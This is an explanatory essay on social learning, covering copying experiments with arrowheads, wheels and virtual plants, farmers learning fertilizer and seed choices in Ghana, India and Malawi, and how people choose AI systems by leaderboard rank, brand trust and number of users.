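Students copied the useless color along with everything else. In the first season, the statistical association between length and color, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.83 after the first hunt and 0.19 after 24 hunts of experimenting. Archaeologists Robert Bettinger and Jelmer Eerkens had seen a similar contrast in real arrowheads from about AD 300 to 600. In central Nevada, features such as length and width tended to vary together, whereas in eastern California they varied more independently. Bettinger and Eerkens suggested that Nevadans had copied whole designs from successful people, while Californians had experimented with each feature. The game shows that copying and experimenting can produce these patterns. But Mesoudi and O'Brien acknowledge that part of the result is unsurprising, because everyone had to copy someone on the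 first hunt.

### Attention that meant nothing

Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi (2012), in *Adult Learners in a Novel Environment Use Prestige-Biased Social Learning*, used the arrowhead game to compare success with prestige. They told 113 students that the other players were people, although a computer generated them, and left out the 27 percent who did not believe this. When students considered copying an arrowhead, they saw how many seconds each other player had spent looking at it. The computer chose these times at random, so they did not indicate which design was best.

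In the first two seasons, students had only the viewing times to guide their choices. Each extra second of viewing raised the odds that they would choose an arrowhead by an estimated 2 to 5 percent, although only two of the four estimates were statistically significant. At the highest estimate, 13 extra seconds would raise the odds by about 84 percent.

In the third season, students also saw figures for recent hunting success. Viewing times and success predicted their choices about equally well, although Atkisson and colleagues had expected students to rely on success instead. In a comparison of statistical models, the one based on viewing times had a 65 percent probability of being the best and the one based on success had 35 percent. Atkisson and colleagues suggest that people are so used to relying on attention in everyday life that they kept doing so in the game.

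This explanation is reasonable, since nobody told the students that the times were random. But the comparison did not include a model in which students ignored both cues, so two equally weak influences would also have tied. The paper also leaves unclear whether the success figures belonged to the person who made an arrowhead or to the players looking at it, whose success would be a less direct guide to its quality. The players in Brand and colleagues' quiz could see one another's scores plainly, and most preferred scores to copy counts.

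Students copied more when they were doing badly. Those who copied had lower recent scores than those who looked at a design but kept their own. Atkisson and colleagues also expected students to rely more on attention after the best design changed, but found little sign of this. They suggest the change may have been too small to notice.

### Better wheels without better explanations

Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration*, studied a wheel that most of them had used in a 2019 experiment. The wheel rolls down a one-meter sloping track and has a movable weight on each of its four spokes. Each weight has 12 positions, which gives 20,736 designs. The wheel turns more easily when the weights are near the center, and gets a better start when its center of mass is toward the top and right. The fastest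 designs balance these two effects.

In the 2019 experiment, 70 students in Lille formed 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries and, except for the first in each chain, saw the previous student's last two wheel designs and their speeds. Average speed on the final try rose from 123.6 meters an hour for the first students to 145.7 for the last; the maximum possible was about 154. After their tries, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. They did better than chance, but the last students in the chains did no better than the first.

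The wheels improved because students could keep changes that worked and drop the rest, which required accurate timing but no knowledge of physics. Still, their designs tended to have more weight toward the top and right, which suggests they had some useful intuitions about how to give the wheel a good start. Students in another 14 chains could also pass on written explanations, but their wheels did not improve any faster.

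In the 2025 experiment, each of 200 participants worked alone for five tries. Some first received an explanation from an earlier participant, which was correct, covered only one of the two effects, or was misleading. The misleading explanation was that the wheel goes faster when the horizontal weights are closer to the center than the vertical ones. After their five tries, participants wrote their own explanations.

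| Explanation | Gave it at the end after receiving it | Gave it at the end after receiving none |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45% | 0% |
| Weights near the center | 63% | 43% |
| Weight toward the top and right | 45% | 18% |
| Misleading | 30% | 0% |

People in every group tried nearly five different designs in five tries, so receiving an explanation did not make them experiment less. But those who received one mostly tried designs that fit it, so people with the misleading explanation seldom built a wheel that could prove it wrong. Their wheels still improved a little from one try to the next, which may have seemed to confirm the explanation.

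On a final try that paid triple, people who had received the misleading explanation did about as well as those who had received no explanation, while people with the correct explanation did better. But the wheel gave exact results within a minute, and a false explanation could last much longer when results are slow or noisy, as they are for most opaque practices.

### Appealing solutions that do not work

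Unlike people in these chains, the 480 participants in *The emergence and cultural persistence of ineffective solutions*, by Saral, Singh and colleagues, could choose whom to copy. They fed nine virtual plants with blue, yellow or red nutrients, which cost 2, 6 and 10 points. Each plant needed only one nutrient of any color, so the best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient, for a total of 18 points. Participants worked in chains of four generations of three people. After six tries, they wrote advice for the next generation. Each member of that generation saw three people's advice and latest scores, then chose one person to learn from.

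In half of the chains the plants were gray, and average scores rose by about 17 points per generation. In the other half the plants were colored, and scores did not clearly improve. The most common solution in these chains was to match the color of the nutrients to the color of the plant, using blue for a blue plant and a mix of blue and red for a purple one. This cost about five times as much as the best solution and had no benefit.

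Participants usually chose the top scorer, 72 percent of the time in the gray chains and 78 percent in the colored ones. But those in the colored chains tried fewer different solutions, an average of 4.6 in six tries compared with 5.4 in the gray chains, and their solutions were more alike. Learners who copy the best of several similar solutions can't find one that nobody has tried.

Luck also made good solutions harder to recognize. In each try, every fed plant produced the same random number of points, between 60 and 100. The best solution therefore averaged about 80 points more than color matching, but would score higher in only about 70 percent of comparisons of one try with each.

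### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

People in these experiments often copied less than they should have. In 2011, Mesoudi let players of an arrowhead-design game choose on each hunt whether to experiment alone, copy the top scorer, copy the majority, copy at random or average everyone's designs. They experimented alone on 78 percent of hunts, copied the top scorer on 19 percent and used each of the other three methods on about 1 percent. Copying the top scorer more often would have helped them. Derex and colleagues also note in their review that participants conform less than would maximize their earnings.

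Small stakes may partly explain this reluctance. Mesoudi and O'Brien paid everyone $8, and Atkisson and colleagues paid between $2 and $8 depending on performance. A student who designed a bad arrowhead lost some points, and trying out designs may have been more fun than copying. A pregnant woman in Yasawa who tried eating moray eel would risk her baby's health. Since Kameda and Nakanishi's participants copied more when searching cost more, laboratory experiments probably underestimate how much people copy when trial and error is dangerous.

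People also differ widely in how often they copy, which the averages do not show. In a group that copies in 20 percent of rounds, everyone may copy occasionally, or a fifth of the members may copy in every round. In the second case, the habitual copiers depend entirely on the others to notice when conditions change. Efferson and colleagues saw such differences among their students in Zurich.

An hour in a laboratory also leaves little time to build skill. Derex and colleagues tested how much this matters by having 570 people combine simple items into tools and use the tools to build virtual totem poles. Some people did four 25-minute sessions each. Others worked in chains of four, with one session per person, and received the previous person's list of discoveries. Both arrangements took 100 minutes in total, but people who did all four sessions scored about 285 points more than the chains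 (95 percent interval 147 to 423).

By the last session, people in the chains spent an average of 8.7 minutes rebuilding what they had inherited, while those who had made the discoveries themselves spent 3.2. Newcomers had a written record of the recipes but had not practiced them. For the same reason, a new farmer who copies a neighbor's methods may not match the neighbor's harvest, at least at first.

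The biggest difference from ordinary life may be how accurately players could measure success. In Mesoudi and O'Brien's game, the random error in a score had a standard deviation of only 5 calories, while the best peak was worth 85 calories more than the next best. One hunt with the design at each peak was enough to tell which was better. A farmer comparing two techniques in two fields would need decades of harvests to be as sure.

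## Farmers who learn from their neighbours' harvests

Most field crops give a farmer only one result a year, and the seed, the weather and the pests can all change before the next. Rain can fall on one side of a village and miss the other, and soil can vary within a few hundred meters. A farmer who chooses the wrong method can lose a season's income.

Research on how farmers take up new methods began largely with Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross's 1943 study of hybrid corn in Iowa, which supplied the adoption figures that Henrich later used to argue for conformity. Farmers usually first heard about the seed from salesmen, but most often credited their neighbors with persuading them. They were also cautious, typically planting hybrid seed on about 30 percent of their corn land when they first tried it (Stone 2007, *Agricultural Deskilling and the Spread of Genetically Modified Cotton in Warangal*).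 But Ryan and Gross did not know whose harvests each farmer had seen, so they could not tell whether farmers were learning from their neighbors' results or just following their neighbors.

### Pineapple growers in Ghana

In the 1990s, many farmers in the Akwapim South district of Ghana started growing pineapples for export to Europe. In three of the district's villages, the share of farmers growing them rose from less than 10 percent in 1990 to more than 46 percent in 1997. Pineapples respond strongly to fertilizer, but the growers disagreed about how much to use. The agriculture ministry recommended more than ten times the average amount they applied. Testing different amounts was difficult because exporters needed to harvest a whole plot on one day, and the plants would ripen together only if they all got the same treatment. A farmer could therefore test only one amount per plot.

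In *Learning About a New Technology* (2008), Conley and Udry used a survey of 180 households, interviewed about every six weeks from 1996 to 1998. To map who learned from whom, interviewers asked each farmer whether they had ever gone to any of seven randomly chosen people from the same village for advice about the farm. Conley and Udry counted two farmers as linked if either reported going to the other for advice. The median farmer had two links, and probably had other advisers whom the interviewers did not ask about. Information apparently did not travel much further than these direct links, because villagers considered it improper to gossip about a third person's farming.

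The harder problem was separating learning from shared conditions. Suppose two farmers have adjacent plots, and the soil becomes wet enough to make extra fertilizer worthwhile. One farmer uses more and gets a good harvest. The other plants a few months later, while the soil is still wet, and also uses more. The second farmer seems to have copied the first, but both may have been responding to the wet soil.

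Conley and Udry therefore looked for surprising profits. They compared each plot's profit with the median for plots that were usually within a kilometer, had grown at about the same time, and matched it in whether they had received any fertilizer. A profit higher than the median was good news about the amount of fertilizer used, and a lower one was bad news. They also accounted for how much fertilizer other nearby farmers were using, since those farmers faced similar rain and weeds whether or not they gave anyone advice. Some farmers had advisers on distant plots, which helped to separate the effects of advice and location.

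For each new planting, they calculated how strongly any good news should push a farmer toward a different amount of fertilizer. In the simplest case, with one successful neighbor, the index is

*M* = (neighbor's fertilizer per plant − farmer's previous fertilizer per plant) / farmer's experience

Experience is the number of pineapples the farmer had planted since the survey began. *M* is positive if the successful neighbour used more fertilizer than the farmer had, and negative if the neighbour used less. If the neighbour had no unexpected success, *M* is zero. Dividing by experience reflects the assumption that one result has less influence on someone who has already seen many.

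The main analysis covered 107 changes in fertilizer use by 47 farmers, counting cases in which the amount stayed the same as changes of zero. Farmers tended to move toward the amounts that had worked unexpectedly well for their advisers, whether that meant using more or less. An increase of one standard deviation in *M* was associated with an increase of about 4 cedis' worth of fertilizer per plant. This is a large effect compared with average use, which was 2 cedis' worth per plant, or about a tenth of a US cent.

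Farmers also responded to bad news. The median farmer had a 13 percent chance of switching between using fertilizer and using none. A one-standard-deviation increase in bad news about the farmer's previous choice raised this to about 72 percent, while the same increase in bad news about the alternative lowered it to about 5 percent.

The response came mainly from farmers who had taken up pineapples in 1994 or later. They responded to the results of experienced growers but not clearly to those of other beginners. They also responded more to the results of farmers about as wealthy as themselves. These comparisons are less certain than the main result because the sample was too small to test experience, wealth and other characteristics together.

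As a check, Conley and Udry applied the same method to maize and cassava, which farmers in the area had grown together for decades. These farmers had little left to learn about how much labor the crops needed, and Conley and Udry found no clear sign that advisers' results affected how much they used. But when they replaced the advisers with whoever farmed nearby, good news appeared to have a large effect, equal to about a third of average labor use. This effect came from shared conditions, and a researcher who knew only where people farmed could have mistaken it for learning.

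Learning from neighbors did not always lead farmers to the right answer. About a quarter moved toward higher fertilizer use after good news about it, and their profits grew by an average of 122 cedis per plant. About as many cut back after good news about using little or none, but their profits grew by only 62 cedis per plant. These farmers had probably drawn the wrong lesson from a few lucky harvests. Conley and Udry believe that cutting back was a mistake, mainly because nearly all pineapple growers in these villages were using fertilizer when researchers returned several years later.

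Farmers with similar plans may also have chosen one another as advisers. However, interviewers recorded the links between farmers at the start of the survey, and the results for newer growers were similar when Conley and Udry used links predicted from characteristics such as age and clan. A more serious limitation is that pineapple growers were much wealthier than other farmers in the area and may have been unusually willing to learn from others. Conley and Udry also cite an experiment in western Kenya in which Esther Duflo, Michael Kremer and Jonathan Robinson gave randomly chosen farmers information about the profitability of fertilizer. Neither neighbors' results nor farmers' own experience had much influence there.

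### Neighbors with different land

A neighbour's harvest is less useful to a farmer whose land is different. Munshi (2004), in *Social learning in a heterogeneous population*, compared how Indian farmers took up the new wheat and rice varieties of the Green Revolution, which began in the 1960s. Growing conditions varied more within the rice regions than within the wheat regions, and the new rice was sensitive to features of a farm that are hard to observe. Wheat growers responded strongly to their neighbours' experience, while rice growers relied more on experiments on their own land.

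Suppose new varieties of wheat and rice each yield on average 1 sack more than the old ones, but the advantage varies from farm to farm, with a standard deviation of 0.5 sacks for wheat and 3 for rice. A farmer has watched her neighbours long enough to know the average advantage exactly, but she knows nothing about how her land differs from theirs. If the advantage follows a bell curve, the chance that the new variety is better on her farm is about 98 percent for wheat and 63 percent for rice.

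Watching more harvests would not help her with the rice. Averaging over many harvests removes the effects of weather, but it cannot show how her soil differs from everyone else's. She needs to try the rice herself, or get advice from someone who knows which varieties suit her conditions. Broadcasting such advice on regional radio in India seems to have helped, since more farmers took up the new rice after the broadcasts began.

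Farmers can partly correct for differences they can see. In Ghana, Conley and Udry found no significant evidence that growers learned more from people with the same soil type (sandy or clay). The growers may have known how to adjust for soil type, or the sample may have been too small to show a difference.

### Cotton seed in Warangal

Cotton farmers in Warangal, a district in southern India, seem to keep copying one another but learn little from anyone's harvest. Nearly all of them plant hybrids, which they have to buy again every year because seed saved from a hybrid usually yields less. In 2002, India allowed farmers to plant Bt cotton, which is genetically modified to make its own insecticide. In a survey of Warangal shops, its share of seed sales rose from 1 percent in 2003 to 62 percent in 2005. Monsanto, which developed the technology, attributed its spread to farmers who tried it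 on small plots and saw good results.

Stone's surveys of nine villages showed a different pattern. In 2003, about 59 percent of seed choices were brands the farmer had never planted before. Of the 151 households that tried a new brand that year, 70 percent planted all their cotton land with new brands. The comparison with Iowa somewhat exaggerates the difference, because these households typically had only 2 acres of cotton and shops sold seed in one-acre packs. Still, few farmers split a pack, although they could have.

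Villages also had sudden favorites. In Tekumatla, a brand called JK Durga rose to almost 40 percent of seed choices in 2004 and fell to 4 percent a year later. In Gudeppad, the favorite in 2004 was Chitra. Hardly anyone planted it in Oorugonda, 3 kilometers away, although the two villages had the same soils and could buy the same seed.

Past yields often did not explain these choices. A brand called Ganesh gave the highest average yield in Gudeppad in 2003, but its popularity fell sharply the next year. JK Durga's yields had been unremarkable before it became popular. Farmers could rarely give a reason beyond hoping for a good yield. In 2004, 45 percent said they did not know how much water their main variety needed.

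Chitra's popularity came largely from one admired farmer. A seed company gave him a free box of Chitra in 2003, and its representative, who had grown up in Gudeppad, brought other farmers to see the field. Of the 25 Chitra planters who later gave a main reason for their choice, 16 named this farmer. He had harvested about 15 quintals an acre from Chitra (a quintal is 100 kilograms), but three of his other four brands had yielded about 14. A visitor could not have seen this difference in the field, and it is small compared with the standard deviation of yields among Warangal's cotton plantings, which was 3.3 quintals an acre. Chitra had almost disappeared from the village by 2005.

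The farmer may well have been skilled, so his neighbours had some reason to pay attention to him. But a skilled farmer gets good harvests from many kinds of seed. He had planted five kinds, and his neighbours copied the one the company was promoting.

WashU's *New findings in India's Bt cotton controversy* reports Stone's point that the farmers who adopted Bt cotton tended to be prosperous and already had higher yields than their neighbors. Someone who compared their harvests with everyone else's would have credited the seed with some of the yield that came from the farmers' skill and money.

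Stone calls the underlying problem agricultural deskilling, meaning that farmers can no longer combine their own trials with what they learn from others. He blames inconsistent results, rapid change and confusing labels. Of the 78 brands that the surveyed shops sold in 2005, only 24 had been on sale since 2003. Companies sometimes sold the same seed under several names or put different seeds in packs with the same name, so even a farmer who kept careful records might have been mistaken about which seeds they were comparing.

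Seed fads continued long after Bt cotton became standard. Stone, Flachs and Diepenbrock (2014), in *Rhythms of the herd*, analyzed 11 years of seed choices and found that herding had become stronger and that fads came in cycles. Flachs (2019), in *Cultivating Knowledge*, describes the usual pattern as one year of rising popularity, one at the top and one of decline. In 2011, more than 60 percent of cotton-growing households bought one of two brands from the same company, and by 2013 most had abandoned them. Flachs found no brand that clearly yielded more than the others. Older, richer and more experienced farmers did not get better yields.

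Luck could produce some of these cycles. Stone lists average yields for 17 brands in 2003. If all 17 had been equally good and ten farmers had grown each, the brand with the highest average would still have appeared about 1.9 quintals an acre better than the rest. Farmers who switched to it would usually have been disappointed the next year and looked for another. But luck cannot explain why Ganesh lost popularity after an excellent season, or why JK Durga became popular after an ordinary one. Stone and colleagues agree that the cycles come from the farmers' own behavior rather than outside events, although a steady supply of new brands must make it easier to keep switching.

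In a comment published with Stone's 2007 article, Pierre-Benoit Joly suggests a simpler explanation. If most brands are genetically similar, farmers lose little by copying a neighbor or following an advertisement. Flachs later found that no brand clearly yielded more, which supports this view. The fads may therefore have done less harm than they seemed to, at least while farmers chose between similar brands at similar prices. But in 2005 a pack of Bt seed sold for about 1,600 rupees and other hybrids for about 400, so the choice between them mattered. Another commentator, David Mosse, argues that a seed can also show a farmer's social connections or modern outlook. Farmers who choose seed partly for these reasons could seem irrational to a researcher who considers only yields.

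Warangal is harder to compare directly with Ghana, because Conley and Udry tested how individual farmers responded to particular results, while Stone compared the popularity of brands with their yields. Some Warangal farmers may have responded to surprising harvests in ways that don't show up in village totals, and some pineapple growers clearly followed misleading results. Still, the pineapple growers faced the same question for years, so what a neighbor's plot showed about fertilizer in one year was still useful in the next. A result for a cotton brand might be useless once the brand had disappeared or its seed had changed.

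### Who should demonstrate a new method

Governments and companies often ask prominent farmers to demonstrate new methods, assuming that others will copy them. Ariel BenYishay and Mushfiq Mobarak (2019) tested this assumption in 120 villages in Malawi. They promoted a composting method and pit planting, in which farmers plant maize in shallow pits that hold water. In some villages, a government agricultural adviser taught the method. In others, the adviser trained one prominent "lead farmer" or five ordinary "peer farmers", who were supposed to teach everyone else. In a random half of the villages, these teachers could earn a small reward if other farmers learned about the method or used it.

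Peer farmers persuaded the most people when they could earn a reward, but did little without one. Learning a method well enough to teach it takes time, and ordinary farmers had less reason than prominent ones to make the effort. Farmers seemed most convinced by people in the same social group or who farmed under similar conditions, which fits Munshi's finding about wheat and rice. But peer farmers may have had an advantage partly because a villager could hear from several of them and only one lead farmer.

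Lori Beaman and colleagues (2021) studied more directly how many people a farmer needs to learn from, in 200 villages in Malawi. They trained two farmers in each village to use pit planting. In some villages the agricultural adviser chose the two farmers, and in others the researchers chose them using maps of who talked to whom or where people lived. They concluded that most farmers needed to learn about the method from more than one person before they would try it.

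This affects who should receive training. Suppose two farmers are trained and each regularly talks to ten households. If they talk to different households, 20 households hear about the method, each from one farmer. If they talk to the same households, only ten hear about it, but each hears from both farmers. The first arrangement is better if one source is enough to persuade people, and the second if they need two. In the trial, using network maps to choose farmers could spread pit planting further than leaving the choice to the agricultural adviser.

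A second source adds little if both farmers are only repeating what the same trainer told them. If most farmers wait for a second source before adopting a method, one with few users may never spread even if it works well, as happens under conformity.

### Why the same farmers can learn in one case and herd in another

Warangal's farmers are not generally bad at choosing seed. According to Stone, they rely more on experience when choosing rice seed. Most rice is not hybrid, so farmers can replant seed from their own harvest and know what they are planting. Companies also rarely advertise rice seed.

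Bt technology does not prevent learning either. In Gujarat, in western India, farmers obtained the parent plants of an illegal Bt hybrid and began breeding their own versions. In another comment on Stone's article, Esha Shah describes farmers who tested several local parent plants over three or four seasons before settling on one. They could keep testing the same plants and control what went into each cross. They also had advantages that most Warangal farmers lacked, including wealth and badly paid workers, many of them young girls, who did the delicate pollination.

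Paying demonstrators can help or mislead, depending on what other farmers can check. In Malawi, the rewards encouraged people to teach a method that others could try on their own land and that stayed the same from one season to the next. In Gudeppad, the free seed and bus tours drew attention to a brand whose small advantage nobody could see, and more enthusiastic demonstrators would not have made it visible. Ian Scoones, who also commented on Stone's article, asks whether independent field trials and certified seed might help. Reliable labels would at least let a farmer know whether her seed was the same as her neighbor's.

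## Choosing an AI system by leaderboard, brand and number of users

People choosing an AI system have some of the same problems as cotton farmers in Warangal. New versions appear every few weeks, their names are confusing, and a user who gets a plausible answer often can't tell whether it is right. Ian Scoones suggested independent field trials of seed. The nearest equivalent for AI is a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by test scores or by users' votes on which of two answers is better.

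Leaderboards let people choose by success. A well-known brand works more like prestige, because people can rely on a company's reputation without knowing how its models perform. The number of users shows what the majority has chosen. These cues overlap, since a high rank attracts users and some leaderboards rank systems by users' opinions.

### How votes become ranks

The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later took the name LMArena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would penalize models that happened to face strong opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives each AI model a score, and the probability that model A wins a vote against model B is

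*P* = *e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ)

where *a* and *b* are their scores. A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, explain that Arena counts each win twice and treats a tie as one win and one loss.

If A beats B in 60 percent of votes and B beats C in 60 percent, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in both cases. The formula multiplies them to get 2.25 to 1, so it predicts that A will beat C about 69 percent of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. This works if quality is a single scale, but not if C is good at the things A does badly.

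Arena converts the scores to the scale used for chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 of winning a vote. A model with a lead of 100 points wins 64 percent of votes, and one with a lead of 10 points wins about 51 percent.

The votes measure which answers people prefer, and a voter who can't check the facts may prefer a convincing wrong answer to a hesitant right one. Some biases are easier to find. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that, in one set of votes, people favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just used. Arena now corrects for both. In June 2026 it added a ranking for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. This ranking uses signs such as whether users download the resulting files or ask the agent to try again.

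### Publishing the best of 27 tries

A company that tests many versions of a model privately and publishes only the best score will get a higher score, even if all the versions are equally good. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data on 2 million Arena votes and 243 models. It found 27 unnamed variants from Meta on the site in March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. It also found 10 from Google between January and March, and none from academic labs. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

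Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by luck. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the 27 scores will be, on average, about two standard errors too high. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets a minimum of 1,000 votes for a listing. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents of known strength, the standard error is about 11 points, so the top-scoring variant would appear about 22 points better than it is. With 3,000 votes, it would appear about 13 points better.

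A 22-point lead raises a model's chance of winning a vote only from 50 to about 53 percent. It can still change the ranking, because many models have similar scores. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, one scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this gap was within the margin of error. That is true, but a company that submits many variants and keeps the best takes advantage of this margin.

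The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their simulation. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another reports about 50 points from 20. LMArena's simulation gave about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The rough calculation for equally good variants would give about 14.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending Arena, attributes the larger figures to real differences in quality between the simulated variants. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, much more than luck alone would produce. A company that picks a variant because it is better has improved its product. LMArena's operators call such optimization "a positive thing", according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

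This defense is reasonable when voters and later users want the same things, and when users can get the model that earned the score. Neither was certain with Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the version that Meta had released. Someone who chose Llama 4 by its original rank got a different model from the one that was ranked, like a farmer whose seed pack had the right name but different seed inside.

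New votes gradually correct a lucky score. If a model's first 3,000 votes made its score 13 points too high, 3,000 more would roughly halve the error, while 27,000 more would reduce it to about 1 point. But by then the company may have replaced the model.

Private tests also give companies data about what users ask and which answers they like. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together accounted for 29.7 percent. The shares were uneven partly because Arena showed some models much more often. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34 percent of votes, while no model from the smaller company Reka exceeded 3.3 percent. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any company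 may test as many variants as the site has room for.

Singh and colleagues tested whether such data helps by training a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 percent raised the model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on ArenaHard, a test with questions similar to Arena's, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that an AI model judges the answers to ArenaHard's 500 questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much human votes would change. But it suggests that a company can improve a model's results on Arena-style questions without improving the model much in general.

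Arena has since changed some of its rules. In September 2025 it began marking scores based on votes from anonymous testing as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after the model's release. It also began removing votes from people with unusual voting patterns. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that wants a score listed before general release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model.

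But Arena still lets companies test several variants privately and sends them the results without publishing them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and set a public limit, such as three variants at a time. Readers who don't know how many variants a company tested can't tell how much of a high score may be luck. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* adds that the companies Arena ranks also pay it for private evaluations, which could damage public trust even if the payments never affect a rank.

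### How easily ranks change

Huang and colleagues found that removing 0.003 percent of the votes could change which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena. They searched for the votes that most affected the ranking, so removing the same number at random would rarely have this effect. The result mainly shows that the top two models were almost tied. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert judges and carefully written questions, were harder to change.

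People could also change the ranks deliberately. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models to simulate promoting a chosen model through votes, the choice of questions, or the addition of other models to the ranking. Each method could raise some models by 15 to 20 places, and a combination could raise a model by up to 45. Large gains could require thousands of votes, but some models could gain two or three places with less than 2 percent of the total. The simulations don't show how often anyone does this, and a live site can filter out some suspicious votes.

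A model's score depends partly on which rivals it faces, so adding models to a leaderboard can change its rank even if its answers stay the same. For most users, the difference between second and fifth place is probably too uncertain to matter.

### Trust in a brand

Many people trust AI brands they don't use. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 US users of AI assistants in June 2026. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 percent of them, Google's Gemini for 25 percent and Anthropic's Claude for 7 percent. Among people who had heard of an assistant but did not use it, 60 percent ranked Gemini among their three most trusted, compared with 54 percent for ChatGPT and 41 percent for Claude.

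Zou suggests that ChatGPT and Gemini benefit from the fame of the companies behind them. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Respondents had heard of about six of the eight assistants on average. If they ranked only those six, random picks would put each one in the top three half the time, so ChatGPT's top-three rate of 54 percent is only slightly above chance.

People trusted an assistant much more if they used it. Among Claude users, 76 percent ranked it in their top three, 35 points more than among non-users. The gap for ChatGPT was 24 points, so about 78 percent of its users must have ranked it in their top three. The two assistants were therefore trusted about equally by their own users, and Claude's gap is larger because fewer non-users trusted it.

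Zou concludes that people come to trust the less established assistants by using them. But the same figures could appear if using Claude had no effect on trust. Suppose 56 percent of the people who have heard of Claude trust it, and nobody changes their mind. If 58 percent of those who trust it and 23 percent of those who don't trust it use it, then 76 percent of users and 41 percent of non-users will trust it, as in the survey. People who tried Claude and disliked it may also have stopped using it, and the survey would then count them as non-users.

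Comparisons by people who know both assistants are more useful. Of the 592 people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59 percent placed Claude higher, but some of them may have tried Claude because they were already unhappy with ChatGPT. Zou acknowledges that a survey at one point in time can't separate experience from self-selection, and proposes following people over time or having them try an assistant. A good experiment would give a random half of non-users free access to an assistant and later compare how much the two halves trust it.

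### What a large number of users shows

An AI assistant may be popular partly because it came out first. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed 388 people in late 2025, mainly through technology forums. Of the 139 people who rated ChatGPT, 100 had started with it, and they gave it an average of 4.16 out of 5. The 39 who had used another AI tool first gave it an average of 2.82. Awan and colleagues suggest that people judge later tools against the first one they used. Some of the difference could also arise because people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it had stopped using it before the survey, and so didn't rate it.

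People who stay with their first tool may still use others. In the same survey, 82 percent of people used at least two assistants. In Zou's sample, which was closer to the general population of AI users, about four in five had tried a second assistant, but only 43 percent had different main assistants for different tasks.

The number of users was a poor guide to how satisfied they were. Two thirds of Awan and colleagues' respondents used ChatGPT, while about a quarter used Claude and a quarter used the Chinese assistant DeepSeek. The average ratings were 3.78 for ChatGPT, 3.80 for Claude and 3.78 for DeepSeek. This doesn't show that the assistants were equally good, because each group rated a tool it had chosen, and the groups might have used them for different tasks.

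*Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) cites a 2018 experiment by Alexander and colleagues in which seeing others use AI increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was. Following others can be sensible, because an accuracy figure may come from an unfamiliar test, while coworkers have probably tried the system on the kind of work the learner needs to do. But if the coworkers also adopted it because others had, the number of them using it adds little evidence that it works well.

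People may also follow a majority to protect themselves. Kornowicz and colleagues asked people in the United Kingdom to imagine a first assignment at a consulting firm. In the story, their colleagues or their manager usually asked either an AI tool or a senior analyst for help. The participant's character then used one of the two, and the client disliked the report. Participants reported more regret when the character had gone against the usual practice. They also reported more regret when the character had used AI than when the character had asked the analyst, but this difference was smaller when AI was the usual choice. Whether the example came from colleagues or the manager made no clear difference.

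The experimenters assigned the choices and measured only imagined regret, so the study doesn't show which option people would have picked. It also concerned whether to use AI at all, not which system to use. But it suggests that an employee might choose a popular assistant because a failure would be easier to excuse. If employees choose this way, an assistant's popularity is weaker evidence of its quality, just as a common taboo is less likely to be useful if people keep it only to avoid a scolding.

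### How quickly a reputation goes out of date

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that combines nine tests into one score. The top-ranked model on this index changed in less than three weeks in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on October 28, when only selected users could try it. By November 17, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was second. The next day, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis (2026) called a small gain over Carbon.

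The models that led earlier in the year had lost their places by June. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 began the year with 50 points, one ahead of Anthropic's best model and two ahead of Google's. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Claude Fable 5 was first in June. Choosing the leader did not always help, since Artificial Analysis (2026) noted later that month that Fable 5 was not available for use.

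All of these models came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so the companies' reputations outlasted those of their models. Someone who picked GPT-5.2 in January and never switched would have been far behind by November, while someone who always used OpenAI's newest model would have had the second-ranked one. Staying with a leading brand may therefore put users at little disadvantage if they keep up with new versions. But people who consider only famous brands could easily overlook a good newcomer.

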